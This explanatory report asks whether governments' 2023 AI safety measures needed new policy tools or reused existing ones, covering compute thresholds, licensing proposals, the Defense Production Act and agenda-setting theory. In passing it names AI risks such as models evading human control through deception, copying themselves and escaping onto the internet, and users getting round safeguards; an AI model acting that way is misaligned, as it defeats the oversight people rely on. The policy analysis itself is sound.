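# Did the AI safety policies of 2023 need new tools, or were the tools already there?

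## What governments adopted in 2023, and what counts as an available tool

Before 2023, governments that regulated artificial intelligence mostly went after harms already visible in ordinary use, such as biased hiring software, opaque credit scoring and faulty medical devices. In 2023 they took up a different worry. General-purpose models, single systems that can write, program and answer questions across many fields, might help someone make a biological weapon or run a large cyberattack, or might slip out of their developers' control. Most of the public first met such a model on 30 November 2022, when the company OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT. By the end of 2023 the United States, the United Kingdom, China, the European Union and the G7 group of rich democracies had each produced at least one AI measure. The main ones, in date order:

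- 26 January: the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a standards agency that does not regulate, released its AI Risk Management Framework, voluntary guidance for organisations that build or use AI.
- 21 July: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight promises, testing before release among them, in the White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023).
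- 15 August: the Chinese central government's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) took effect, with binding duties for anyone offering such services to the public in mainland China.
- 30 October: President Biden signed *Executive Order 14110* (2023), which the Federal Register printed two days later and which made developers of the largest models report to the federal government.
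- 30 October: the G7 leaders welcomed a voluntary code of conduct for developers of the most advanced systems, one of four parts of the package in the European Commission's *G7 Leaders' Statement on the Hiroshima AI Process* (2023).
- 1 November: 28 countries and the EU, meeting at Bletchley Park in England, agreed the *Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023).
- The same week: the U.S. Department of Commerce (2023) announced a US AI Safety Institute, with NIST in charge of it.
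- 2 November: Britain launched its own institute to test new models before and after release, as the UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute* set out.
- 8 December: the European Parliament and the EU's member states struck a political deal on the AI Act, a date recorded in ERA Portal Austria's *Council and EP reach agreement on Artificial Intelligence Act* (2023).

Of these, only China's measures and Biden's order put legal duties on companies in 2023. Biden's order did so for developers of very large models, until President Trump revoked it in January 2025. The AI Act still needed formal approval, and the timetable in the European Commission's *Commission welcomes political agreement on Artificial Intelligence Act* gave developers of general-purpose models twelve months to comply after the Act entered into force. The rest were guidance, promises, declarations and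 new offices.

Not everything governments adopted in 2023 was about catastrophe. NIST's framework, for example, also covers job and loan decisions. The plainest statement about catastrophe is in the Bletchley Declaration, where governments acknowledged the potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models. Biden's order addressed the same concern in its definition of the "dual-use foundation models" it covered. These are broadly trained models with at least tens of billions of parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets) that perform well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks posing a serious risk to security or public health. The order gave three examples: helping non-experts make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, finding and exploiting software flaws automatically, and evading human control through deception.

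### The lack-of-levers explanation

A policy lever, tool or instrument is any means a government uses to change what others do, such as a legal duty, a licence, a subsidy, a test or a negotiated promise. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, listed fifteen that are relevant to technology and national security, and said the list was incomplete. Nine are aimed at particular functions, and six strengthen the others.

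According to the lack-of-levers explanation, governments neglected catastrophic AI risk before 2023 because they had no workable tool for acting on it. This explanation makes two claims. The first is that no available tool would have worked, and the second is that this caused the neglect, rather than ministers being unaware of the risk, not believing in it, or having other priorities. The first claim could be true and the second false, because ministers who thought the risk was imaginary would not have acted on it even if they had the tools.

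In *Prime Minister's speech on AI*, Sunak (2023) gave two reasons for not rushing to regulate. The first was a principled presumption in favour of innovation. The second was the difficulty of writing sensible laws for something "we don't yet fully understand". He also complained that the only people testing the safety of AI were the organisations developing it. Either reason could explain the absence of law, and the speech does not show which one mattered more.

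The best evidence for the explanation would be 2023 measures that relied on authority, methods or offices nobody had a year earlier, or officials who said on record before ChatGPT that they wanted to act but had no way to do it. Attempts to use old powers on AI that failed because those powers did not cover it would also support the explanation. The evidence against it would be measures assembled from old statutes, published methods and existing staff, particularly where someone had publicly proposed that very use and governments had not acted on it.

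Governments can build some of the tools they lack. Britain's institute grew out of a taskforce that, according to Infosecurity Magazine, began in April 2023 as the Foundation Model Taskforce. By November the government said it had spent four months building a team that could evaluate frontier models, and Sunak put the investment at £100 million. If a capability takes a few months to build once a prime minister wants it, its absence in 2022 explains little, and may itself be a result of neglect. But funding does not reliably produce a missing measurement method on schedule. This report therefore has to consider both whether a tool was missing and how hard it would have been to get.

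### Four tests of availability

An old statute does not by itself settle whether a tool was available in 2023. A law of 1950 allowed the president to demand information from companies, but general words in an old law may not cover a new object, and no one can be sure until an agency tries to use them and perhaps a court rules. Even an agency with clear authority to demand safe products can do little if it cannot tell a safe product from a dangerous one, or if it has no staff to do the work.

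Some American AI rules had little effect even though the government had the authority to impose them. In December 2020 President Trump signed Executive Order 13960, which legally required federal agencies to list their uses of AI every year. The German Marshall Fund, a transatlantic policy institute, recorded in its tracker of federal AI policy that most agencies failed to submit the lists. Only 5 of 41 major agencies produced the action plans that the White House had requested under related orders and guidance, and the Department of Energy's submission read "none", although the department had AI projects under way.

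Hence four tests, each applied to the position before ChatGPT:

1. Was there legal authority to use the tool?
2. Was there a working technical method, so that officials could tell whom the duty covered and whether anyone had met it?
3. Had someone publicly proposed using the tool on AI?
4. Were there staff and money to run it?

Drink-driving in Britain shows how a tool can pass one test and fail another. In 1925 Parliament made it an offence to be drunk in charge of a motor vehicle, so the authority to prosecute existed. But for decades afterwards the police had no quick roadside measure of drunkenness. A doctor examined the suspect, perhaps had him walk a straight line, and gave an opinion that a defence lawyer could challenge. Practical breath-testing devices arrived in the 1950s, but the police had no authority to impose the test at the roadside until 1967, when Parliament set a limit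 of 80 milligrams of alcohol per 100 millilitres of blood and gave constables the power to demand a breath sample. Even after 1967, a police force with no devices in its cars would have failed the fourth test.

The tests do not weigh equally. A tool that fails only the third, because nobody had suggested it, is poor support for the lack-of-levers explanation; it looks more like lack of attention. Failure on the second is much stronger support. Failure on the fourth depends on how long hiring takes. Voluntary measures are a special case, because a government needs no statute to ask a company for a promise. For the White House commitments the first test is therefore almost free, and the difficulty lies elsewhere: the companies promised testing partly by independent experts, which presupposes that there were tests and experts. (The German Marshall Fund noted that even a voluntary promise might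 acquire legal force, since the Federal Trade Commission can treat a broken public commitment as a deceptive practice. The promises would first have to be more measurable than they were.)

Once the tests have shown what existed, each measure, or each part of one, can be classified as *reused* if officials applied an old power to its usual kind of target, *adapted* if they gave an old power a new target or a new standard, and *new* if there was no earlier authority or method. The British reform of 1967 contained all three. Courts went on fining and disqualifying drivers as before, the 80-milligram limit gave an old prohibition a new standard, and the roadside breath test was a power the police had not had. It therefore makes sense to classify the parts of a law separately. The line between adapted and new is a matter of judgement, and people who disagree about whether governments lacked tools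 will often be disagreeing about where to draw it.

### Why the line falls at 30 November 2022

Political attention to AI rose steeply after ChatGPT appeared, but statutes and the technical literature did not change overnight. The day before ChatGPT's release, 29 November 2022, is a convenient date for listing the tools governments already had, because any tool available then existed for reasons unrelated to the later surge of attention.

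It can mislead, though, as the first item in the list of measures shows. NIST began work on its framework before ChatGPT's release, but published it eight weeks afterwards, which makes it look like a response. Davis Wright Tremaine (2023), an American law firm, traced the work to an instruction from Congress in the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020. NIST's *AI RMF Development* (2021) lists a request for information in July 2021, a concept paper that December, and two drafts and two workshops in 2022. About 240 organisations had sent comments. The framework was in its second draft when ChatGPT was released.

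The AI Act has a similar history. The European Commission proposed it in April 2021, nineteen months before ChatGPT, but its rules for the most powerful general-purpose models were added later, so no single date fits the whole act. China's measures rely on rules for synthetic media that were dated 25 November 2022, shortly before ChatGPT's release, and took effect the following January. It therefore makes sense to date each component by when people did the work rather than when a government announced the result.

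Comparing November 2022 with late 2023 also creates a distortion in the opposite direction, because it suggests that only attention changed in between, when the technology changed too. OpenAI released GPT-4, a considerably stronger model, in March 2023. Governments that acted that autumn were looking at more capable systems than those their predecessors had ignored, and some would say they acted for that reason, not because of any shortage or discovery of tools.

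### Compute, and why people count it

Several of the measures depend on "compute", which in regulation usually means training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The word can also mean the hardware that runs AI. Training compute is measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations. Computers store most non-whole numbers in floating-point form, as a whole number scaled by a power of a fixed base (for example, 1.5 is 15 × 10⁻¹). Adding or multiplying two such numbers is one operation. Biden's order includes a similar definition.

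A total is not a speed. Chip makers quote FLOP per second; training compute is how many operations a developer has used altogether. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, an article from The George Washington Journal of Law & Technology, compares the total to the distance a car has travelled. The order used both quantities, and they fit together. It covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and computing clusters with a theoretical capacity of 10²⁰ operations per second. Dividing the one by the other gives

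10²⁶ ÷ 10²⁰ = 10⁶ seconds, or about eleven and a half days.

Real clusters run well below their theoretical maximum. At 40 per cent of it, the same training run takes about a month.

Developers can also estimate a language model's training compute in advance with the rule of thumb C ≈ 6ND, where C is training compute, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data. For Meta's Llama 3.1, with 405 billion parameters and roughly 15 trillion tokens, the estimate is about 3.6 × 10²⁵, which is above the EU AI Act's threshold of 10²⁵ and below the American one.

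Developers count compute because it predicts results. Researchers have found scaling laws, under which a model's error on text it has not seen falls smoothly as compute, data and parameters grow together. Developers responded by using more compute, and the amount behind notable models grew four- to fivefold a year between 2010 and May 2024. A model's abilities are harder to forecast than its error rate. Early versions of GPT-3, a 2020 OpenAI model, scored close to zero on arithmetic until compute reached around 2 × 10²² operations, when performance jumped well above chance. Some researchers attribute such jumps to all-or-nothing scoring. The law journal article points out that this may not matter much to a regulator, since a right answer is often what counts.

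Compute thresholds appeal to regulators mostly for practical reasons. A developer cannot train a model without compute, can estimate the amount beforehand, and can let others verify it afterwards. Large amounts cost millions of dollars, so a high enough threshold doesn't affect universities and small firms. Like the 80-milligram limit, a compute threshold is a proxy for what people care about, but a looser one. Small specialised models can be dangerous. When researchers used MegaSyn, a drug-discovery tool, to search for poisons, it proposed tens of thousands of toxic molecules within six hours. Fine-tuning and better prompting can also add as much capability as increasing training compute fivefold, or in some cases more than twentyfold.

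A fixed compute threshold also becomes less effective as algorithms improve, because the same capability takes less compute. One estimate in the article is that better algorithms are equivalent to a doubling of compute every nine months. If that rate had held for the three years after Biden's order, a model needing 10²⁶ operations in October 2023 would have needed about a sixteenth as many by October 2026, or roughly 6 × 10²⁴, which is also below the European threshold. For such reasons, the article treats a threshold as a filter that triggers closer inspection and recommends a procedure for revising it.

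The United States has since tried selecting models by their capabilities. Under a June 2026 order, described in the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, classified benchmarking of a model's cyber capabilities determines whether it is a "covered frontier model". The Federal Register text leaves the decision to the director of the National Security Agency. Benchmarking measures the danger more directly than a count of operations does, but it requires a model to test, whereas a developer can calculate 6ND before training starts.

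## The view that governments had lacked the tools

Hardly anyone has argued outright that governments neglected catastrophic AI risk because they lacked the tools to deal with it. The closest statement is in *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development* (2021), published fifteen months before ChatGPT. Jess Whittlestone, a researcher at Cambridge, and Jack Clark, of the AI company Anthropic, wrote that governments "lack the tools to intervene in a timely and effective manner". But they meant AI in general, and their examples were facial recognition, deepfakes, biased software and recommendation systems that radicalise people. In May 2023 two US senators, Lindsey Graham and Christopher Coons, complained in similar terms about American law. Other writers only imply the view, by listing what regulators would need but did not have, or by admitting that they had little to recommend. None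 of these people said that the lack of tools explained the neglect.

Anyone who wants to make a proper case that governments lacked the tools has to assemble it from people who were mostly arguing for something else. The case has three versions, and any one of them can be true without the others. The legal version is that no law applied to the developer of a general-purpose model as such. The measurement version is that there was no method officials could use to measure how dangerous a model was. The proposal version is that nobody had written down a policy specific enough for an official to adopt.

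### No law reached the developer

The legal version of this view was aired publicly on 16 May 2023, when a US Senate subcommittee questioned Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, Gary Marcus, a psychologist known for criticising current AI methods, and Christina Montgomery of IBM. According to *Transcript* (Hendrix, 2023), Altman asked for a new agency that would license any effort above a certain scale of capabilities and could revoke the licence. He also wanted independent audits and specific tests that a model would have to pass before release, such as a test of whether it could copy itself and escape onto the internet. Marcus wanted a safety review like the one American regulators give new medicines, and a monitoring agency able to recall products. Senator Lindsey Graham listed three time-tested ways to protect consumers from a product, namely statutes, lawsuits and agencies, and called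 the statutory schemes "nonexistent here". He pointed out that nobody can build a nuclear power plant without a licence from a commission. According to the law firm Pillsbury, OpenAI went further six days later and argued for an international authority that could inspect systems and restrict their deployment.

Montgomery disagreed. She wanted Congress to regulate particular uses of AI, and she said existing regulators had made clear that they could act in their own fields. Coons replied that those regulators were short of resources and lacked many of the statutory powers they needed.

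Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), in *Frontier AI Regulation*, gave this version a much fuller argument in July. The 24 contributors came from universities, think tanks and companies, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft among them. They began from the observation that many existing and proposed AI rules apply to the setting in which someone uses a model, such as policing or critical infrastructure. That works when the danger comes from an identifiable user in a known sector. They gave three reasons why it would fail for frontier models:

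- Dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly, during development or after release, so a regulator cannot list the risky users beforehand.
- Safeguards against misuse are unreliable, because users keep finding ways round them.
- Models spread quickly through open release, imitation and theft, and may reach criminals or hostile governments whom no sector regulator can control.

They concluded from this that regulation has to start with the developer, before release. It would need a process for setting safety standards, visibility into what developers are doing, and a way to secure compliance. Regulators would gain visibility through registration, compulsory reports, audits and protection for whistleblowers. Compliance measures could run from voluntary certification through fines to licences. A licence to deploy a model would resemble drug approval. A licence to develop one would be more unusual,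 but American law has precedents. Experimental aircraft need a special certificate, and most people who handle certain dangerous pathogens must register with the government and accept inspections.

The paper is more cautious than the witnesses at the hearing. Its contributors thought licensing might be excessive for the models of the day, and they took no position on whether a new or an existing agency should do the work. They also said rules for particular sectors would "likely leave a subset" of the severe risks unaddressed, which is a weaker claim than saying no law applied.

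A call for a new agency also does not show that the old ones were powerless. A witness may simply prefer a purpose-built regulator, and a company may prefer one it has helped to design. The idea of licensing was not new either. Anderljung and colleagues cite a poll from January 2022, ten months before ChatGPT, in which 52 per cent of respondents supported a regulator that would approve certain AI systems in advance, as the Food and Drug Administration does for drugs. But the statute was missing, and here the legal version of the view is strong. *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models* concludes that a robust regime for tracking and licensing models would "almost certainly require new legislation", though it allows that existing powers might achieve some of the regime's goals. The legal version is therefore more convincing about licences than about the other building blocks,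 because a government can publish standards or ask for information without controlling who may build a model.

### No method could measure the danger

Whittlestone and Clark define measurement as gathering information that reduces uncertainty about something, and monitoring as doing so continuously. Governments in 2021 did little of either for AI. They convened experts when a problem came up, which was slow. Nobody had an accepted way to assess an AI system's impact or give assurance that it was sound. For some properties, such as robustness (whether a system keeps working in unfamiliar conditions), good measures might not exist. Progress in robotics was hard to measure because physical settings vary so much and experiments are expensive.

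Yet the paper argued that the policy problems of AI were "not inherently illegible", since researchers were already producing benchmarks, datasets and published results that officials could collect. It cited a government success from 2019, when NIST tested more than a hundred facial recognition systems, found that accuracy differed between demographic groups, and published some 1,200 additional pages of technical analysis. On this account, governments lacked a permanent staff to do such work across the field. That is much more a failure of the fourth test of availability, which concerns staff and money, than of the second.

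They even proposed something close to a measure of 2023. They wrote that the computing power used to develop a language model is directly related to its potential for benefit and harm, so governments could learn early who was about to build a highly capable system by watching where companies used large amounts of computing power. However, they did not want officials to have more access to a company's information than an ordinary customer has. Their scheme would not have required developers to report training runs, and none of the eight pilot projects they suggested would have tested whether a language model could help make a weapon.

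Anderljung and colleagues are the better source for a real gap in method. They said in 2023 that there was no "robust, comprehensive suite of evaluation methods" for the dangers of frontier models. Part of the difficulty is logical, because testers can show that a model is able to do something dangerous by getting it to do it, but they can't show that it is unable to by failing. A better prompt, further training or a connection to other software may succeed later. Users found, for instance, that asking a model to reason step by step improved its answers considerably. Years after GPT-3's release, one user found a meaningless string of letters that made it malfunction in a way nobody had documented.

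*The Closing Window* (2026) still describes work on modelling AI threats as nascent, and says that benchmarks often miss important capabilities. This counts against the measurement version, because if governments acted in 2023 without a satisfactory method, the lack of one cannot have been what stopped them in 2022. Similarly, Parliament banned drunk driving four decades before the police could use a roadside breath test. A defender of the version can answer that the governments of 2023 had to settle for poor substitutes, such as counting compute or asking companies to test their own models. That may be right, but how well the measures worked doesn't explain why they came so late.

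### No proposal was specific enough

The best evidence for the proposal version of this view comes from people who wanted governments to act. In 2017 Carrick Flynn managed the AI strategy programme at the Future of Humanity Institute, an Oxford research centre. That year, in *Personal thoughts on careers in AI policy and strategy*, a post now marked as no longer endorsed, he told would-be colleagues that work on putting policy into practice was "mostly stalled". Researchers did not know whether to want tighter or looser intellectual property law, a national AI laboratory, or strict liability for accidents. Flynn thought it unwise to propose anything concrete yet, apart from a few robust recommendations, and said this was widely agreed. He argued that mistakes would be hard to undo, because a group that has just lobbied for a law cannot easily ask for its opposite. *Long-term AI policy strategy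 research and implementation*, a career guide for the field, similarly advised newcomers to spend their first years learning "rather than pushing for a specific proposal".

Four years after Flynn's post, the position had not changed much. In April 2023 Luke Muehlhauser of Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds work on AI risk, published *12 Tentative Ideas for US AI Policy*. He recalled writing about two years earlier that it was difficult to know which policy goals would clearly improve the odds of a good outcome. *AI Policy Levers* (Fischer, Leung and colleagues, 2021) catalogued the US government's existing powers around that time, but expressly made no recommendations about using them. Muehlhauser wrote that much had changed since then, and he now listed twelve ideas, including licences for frontier models and for large clusters of chips, compulsory testing, incident reports, and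 emergency switches for data centres. To his knowledge, none was yet detailed enough to implement immediately.

An official who had asked this community for a draft rule in 2021 would probably have received very little, partly because its members were holding back ideas for fear of getting them wrong. The community was also small, and Whittlestone and Clark, who belonged to the same circles, did publish a proposal with pilot projects. None of these accounts mentions an official who asked for a policy and didn't get one.

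Once people wanted this detail, they worked it out quickly, going from a tentative list to a legal threshold in six months. In April 2023 one of Muehlhauser's suggestions for defining a frontier model was training with as much compute as $1 billion could then buy. In July Anderljung and colleagues said their own definition was too imprecise for regulation, but a footnote mentioned 10²⁶ operations, which might be more than had been used to train any model so far. In October the same number appeared in Biden's order. The order required only reports, whereas Muehlhauser had wanted licences, so the harder task of drafting licensing rules remained undone.

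Some people still complain that governments lack the tools. The Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* presents the fellowship as a way to start developing "detailed, actionable policy solutions". By then, though, *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, by Fist, Khan and colleagues, had already offered a long list. How specific a proposal has to be is partly a matter of taste, and a government keen to act will fill in more of the details itself.

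### The Collingridge dilemma and the pacing problem

Two older ideas about technology and government make the view sound plausible. The first is a dilemma that David Collingridge described in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). A technology is fairly easy to change early on, when nobody knows what its effects will be, but changing it is slow and expensive by the time the effects are plain, because so many people and firms depend on it. The second, the pacing problem, is that technology develops faster than legislatures and agencies can write rules for it. (Whittlestone and Clark cite Collingridge for a point about speed, which is closer to the pacing problem.) Senator Richard Durbin offered a constitutional explanation at the May hearing, saying that the Senate's founders had meant it to slow things down.

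The pacing problem predicts that governments would be late with general-purpose models. GPT-3 appeared in 2020, and three years is a short time in which to legislate. But it predicts the same delay for every harm those models might do, from false medical advice to help with a bioweapon, so it does not explain why governments would be late on catastrophic risk in particular. It also treats delay as involuntary, though legislators sometimes choose it. Durbin recalled that Congress had been inclined to "get out of the way" of online platforms and give a new industry breathing space.

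Collingridge's dilemma better explains the order in which governments acted. A government that waits for evidence of effects would deal with visible harms before a catastrophe that has not occurred, and governments did roughly that. But the dilemma attributes the delay to ignorance, although people who cite it often want to blame a lack of tools. It holds that control is easiest in the early stage, when governments know least, which implies that useful tools were available during the years of neglect.

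Waiting is also a worse policy for catastrophes than for most harms, since the evidence may come only when the catastrophe happens. A technology can also become hard to control very suddenly. In February 2023 Meta offered researchers access to the weights, or trained parameters, of its language model LLaMA. Anderljung and colleagues note that within a week users had posted them on several websites, where no regulator could realistically recall them. *The Closing Window* therefore recommends that governments track capabilities before the most dangerous systems exist, because a developer could otherwise train and release one without any official knowing. Anderljung and colleagues acknowledge that acting early is also risky, because rules written with too little knowledge may lock in the wrong requirements.

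### What to look for in the measures of 2023

Each version implies something different about how governments put the 2023 measures together.

| Version | What the measures should look like if it is right | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Legal | Binding duties on developers rest on new statutes; where there is no new statute, governments rely on promises, or courts and agencies find that old powers do not stretch | An old law that binds the developer of a general-purpose model |
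| Measurement | Rules avoid setting a level of danger and use substitutes, while governments pay for research into tests | Officials or companies relying on tests that already worked before ChatGPT |
| Proposal | The main ideas first appear in 2023, and drafting takes a long time after ministers decide to act | Earlier documents that say whom to regulate, by what means and above what threshold |

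Some of this evidence will be weak. For example, the measurement version predicts compute thresholds, but regulators with good tests might still want them for their practical advantages.

If governments neglected AI safety because they lacked tools, they should have started to act when a tool became available. If they neglected it because they weren't paying attention, they should have started when the public noticed AI, and looked for tools afterwards. Senator Josh Hawley opened his remarks at a hearing in May 2023 by saying that it could not have taken place a year earlier, because the technology "had not burst into public consciousness".

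## The view that the tools existed and went unused

The opposing view starts from two public reports on what the American government could do about AI under existing law. Both appeared in the spring of 2021, about twenty months before ChatGPT was released. In March, Fischer and colleagues, writing for the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford, went through ten powers. In April, Baker (2021), a former judge and law professor at Syracuse University, examined one of the ten at length in *A DPA for the 21st Century*. Baker asked how far the Defense Production Act (DPA), the Korean War statute that gives presidents powers over private industry, applied to AI.

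### Ten powers and their odds

Fischer and colleagues limited themselves to powers that acted directly on people and firms in the United States. They estimated how likely the government was to use each one on AI for reasons of national security. The odds were their own judgement, based on public documents and the comments of experts. In descending order:

| Power | What the government can do with it | Likelihood of use on AI, as judged in March 2021 |
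|---|---|---|
| Federal research funding | Pay for projects and attach conditions | In use, more likely |
| Foreign investment restrictions | Block or limit foreign stakes in American firms | In use, more likely |
| Export controls | Require a licence to send technology abroad | In use, more likely |
| Visa vetting | Turn away foreign students and workers in key fields | In limited use, more plausible |
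| Expanded visa pathways | Admit more skilled workers | Major reform unlikely |
| Secrecy orders | Forbid disclosure of an invention in a patent application | Possibly in isolated use; extensive use highly unlikely outside a crisis |
| Prepublication screening | Ask researchers to submit papers for security review | Unlikely unless security worries rise substantially |
| Defense Production Act | Make companies supply goods and services for national defence | Unlikely unless security worries rise substantially |
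| Antitrust enforcement | Sue dominant firms, threaten to, or hold back | Unlikely for security reasons |
| "Born secret" doctrine | Classify all information on a subject from the moment anyone produces it | Very unlikely unless security worries rise substantially |

The low odds in the bottom half of the table largely reflect a lack of motive. Fischer and colleagues wrote that the government had "little obvious reason" to use the DPA or antitrust law on AI for security purposes, and that tools which are politically difficult to use in ordinary times become easier to use once people perceive a crisis. This supports the view that concern about AI was scarcer than the power to act on it. But the list slightly overstates the tools available. Secrecy orders cover only patent applications, while AI researchers were posting their results online almost at once. The "born secret" doctrine, from the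 Atomic Energy Act of 1946, applies to nuclear information, so Congress would have had to pass a similar law for AI, which many lawyers would have thought unconstitutional.

Screening papers is the closest thing on the list to a tool against catastrophic misuse, and it had precedents. In the 1980s, after the director of the National Security Agency publicly complained about published research on codes, cryptographers agreed to a voluntary system in which the agency reviewed their manuscripts. In 2011 a federal biosecurity board recommended restricting the content of two papers on adapting the H5N1 bird flu virus to spread between mammals. Fischer and colleagues thought a similar system for AI would be hard to run, because the field was large and fast-moving and its researchers were proud of its openness. They also said there were few if any AI papers the government would have wanted to block.

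Their chapter on export controls describes a case in which officials did try to apply an old power to AI. In November 2018 the Commerce Department asked for comments on controlling "emerging technologies", with AI divided into eleven headings, from neural networks to AI chips. It received 245 comments, including some from Google, Facebook and OpenAI. Many researchers and companies warned that controls would obstruct the exchange of ideas and put American firms at a disadvantage. Although the department had the authority and a list of targets, the one new AI control that Fischer and colleagues could report more than two years later covered software for geospatial imagery.

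None of the ten powers would have required a developer to test a model before releasing it. Testing standards appear in the report only as a subject for further research. Markus Anderljung, one of the report's eight contributors, already knew the existing powers well when he called for new powers over developers in 2023 as lead author of *Frontier AI Regulation*.

### What Baker saw in section 705

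Baker argued that governments can design a workable system for AI if they set out to. Some commentators thought AI ungovernable because the field is broad and many private actors work in secret. Baker called this an "overstatement", since efforts to stop the spread of weapons also have to deal with a great many actors. Congress drafted the Defense Production Act with steel and tanks in mind, but it had renewed the law more than fifty times and widened it to cover critical technologies and public health. The Defense Department alone was using the act about 300,000 times a year to have its contracts filled first.

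Section 705 is the most important part of the law here. It allows the government to survey an industry and, if necessary, compel answers by subpoena. Baker thought it had "obvious application" as officials considered how to increase computing capacity, create datasets and design algorithms. Later in the paper, he said the government could also use it to collect information about AI research and forecast milestones and breakthroughs. He thought this use could matter as much for AI as the government's powers over contracts or foreign investment.

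Fischer and colleagues did not discuss section 705 in their chapter on the DPA. They considered the power to put government contracts first, the power to subsidise production, and a reserve of volunteer executives whom the government can call up in an emergency. They concluded that use of the Act on AI "seems unlikely", which is reasonable for those three, since the government does not run short of software. But omitting section 705 is odd given their own objectives. One was to gain information about AI research, partly to improve foresight, and the only tool they matched with it was research funding.

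The two reports therefore contradict each other less than their conclusions suggest. They largely agreed on supply, since both said the government might use the DPA to secure special chips or computing time. They differed because Baker also considered what the statute let officials find out. Biden's 2023 order relied on that power, and an official looking for it in the spring of 2021 would have found it only in Baker's report.

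Baker expected controversy once the government turned from defence contractors to commercial AI companies, and he listed six likely legal arguments against new uses of the DPA. Companies might argue, for example, that the matter was unrelated to national defence, that the demand violated their right to free speech or their protection against unreasonable searches, or that the power had lapsed through disuse. When President George H. W. Bush signed a renewal of the Act in 1992, he objected that in peacetime section 705 "would intrude inappropriately in the lives of Americans" who own and work in businesses. Baker advised the government to test the limits of the law before a crisis, and he left open how far it should inquire into private AI research. Section 705 probably met the test of legal authority, but no one could be sure.

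### The survey of 1994

Baker also noted that the Commerce Department had not published an industry assessment of AI since 1994. The department's Office of Technology Evaluation, which carries out such surveys, kept a list of its completed work, and the list as it stood in December 2020 bears him out. After 1994 the office and its predecessors studied footwear, parachutes, ball bearings and, on four separate occasions, the small explosive devices used in equipment such as ejection seats. They did not return to AI, at least in public. (Baker pointed out that the department could keep a study confidential, and the list includes a 2019 survey of chip design and manufacturing with no public data.)

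A summary of the 1994 study is archived as *Critical Technology Assessment of the U.S. Artificial Intelligence Industry*. Officials chose AI as one of six technologies for a first round of studies, according to the Department of Commerce's *Critical Technology Assessment of the U.S. Superconductivity Industry*, which covered another of the six. For the AI study, the department sent a questionnaire to firms and universities. It estimated the world market at about $900 million a year and described fuzzy logic, a technique then popular in washing machines and camcorders, as "the latest rage". Of the 34 companies that answered a question about America's standing, half said that its lead was eroding and that it was already behind in some areas. Charles (1995) reported the same finding to computer scientists in *US Commerce Department assesses the US artificial intelligence sector*. The summary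 covers market share and military budgets but not accidents or misuse.

The study is a weaker precedent for using section 705 on AI than Baker's remark suggests, because its summary gives two defence authorisation acts as its legal basis and does not mention section 705. But it does show that the federal government had once surveyed AI developers and knew how to do so. Its last conclusion was that "Statistical tracking of AI is inadequate to develop informed policy options". The department's own staff had told it in 1994 that the government knew too little about this industry, yet an office whose job was to send out questionnaires apparently did not send another one on AI for a quarter of a century. That looks much more like a lack of interest than a lack of means, although for most of those years nobody had a pressing reason to ask.

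Neither 2021 report focused mainly on the dangers that governments took up in 2023. Fischer and colleagues asked how the United States might strengthen its own AI industry, weaken a rival's, or keep useful technology for its armed forces. Baker worried about foreign suppliers, and about another country achieving a breakthrough that gave it a decisive advantage. He did not propose using the DPA to find out whether an American company was about to lose control of a model. Both reports are therefore good evidence that powers existed and that people had considered using them for AI, but weaker evidence that anyone had proposed using them against catastrophic accidents. This matters less for section 705 than for most powers, because the legal power to demand answers would be the same whether the questions concerned dangerous capabilities or chip shortages.

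### Problems, proposals and politics

The political scientist John Kingdon offered a general explanation of why known tools can lie unused. In *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), he described three "streams" that run largely independently of one another:

- **Problems** are conditions that people have come to think the government should do something about, often after a disaster or a striking new statistic.
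- **Proposals** are ideas that specialists draft, criticise and revise for years, whether or not any minister has asked for them.
- **Politics** covers elections, the public mood and the balance of organised interests.

Policy changes when problems, proposals and politics come together, a moment Kingdon called a policy window. These windows tend to be short, and they benefit people who already have a proposal and can attach it to the current problem.

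Baker's account of the pandemic illustrates the theory. In April 2020, when hospitals were short of masks and ventilators, President Trump invoked the DPA. By mid-July, however, his administration had used it only sparingly, according to a CNN report that Baker quotes. Later in the year it used the Act eighteen times to direct raw materials to vaccines and treatments. Joe Biden campaigned on using the DPA fully, and as president he used it to clear bottlenecks in vaccine production and to finance factories for tests. Both presidents had the same statute and faced the same disease, so neither a missing tool nor an unnoticed problem can explain the difference in how they used it.

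Applied to AI, the theory predicts that the tools of 2023 would appear in specialists' documents from earlier years. It also predicts that governments would act within months of the public noticing the technology, and would choose tools that were already available, even where others would suit the problem better. Their measures would also be vulnerable to a change in politics, as Biden's order was in January 2025.

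But Kingdon's theory does not rule out the lack-of-levers explanation. A government with no workable proposals cannot use a policy window, so a lack of proposals could have blocked action just as effectively as a lack of concern. The theory is also easy to fit to almost any outcome in hindsight, because one can nearly always find a problem, a proposal and a favourable mood after the event. The argument therefore has to rest on dates showing whether the workable proposals or the officials' concern came last.

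### Buchanan's account from inside the White House

Ben Buchanan was in a good position to know some of those dates. As a Georgetown academic, he argued in *Foreign Affairs* in the summer of 2020 that the United States should shift its focus from data to computing power. He joined the Biden White House in 2021 and later became its special adviser on AI. In ChinaTalk's *Ben Buchanan on AI and Cyber*, an interview recorded in late 2025, he says that he and others had written about the subject in 2019 and 2020, and that "the theory was worked out long before" the government acted. By his account, putting export controls on chips in place then took 2021 and 2022.

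Buchanan attributed the delay to procedure. In one meeting, someone told him that he, the professor, had worked out the theory, but that they were now dealing with practice. Agencies had to agree to cut Nvidia, a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars, off from a huge foreign market, and Buchanan accepted that such a decision ought to face some obstacles. Saif Khan, one of the small group that pushed for it, had contributed to the March 2021 inventory of powers, so in at least this case the people who catalogued the tools overlapped with the people who used them.

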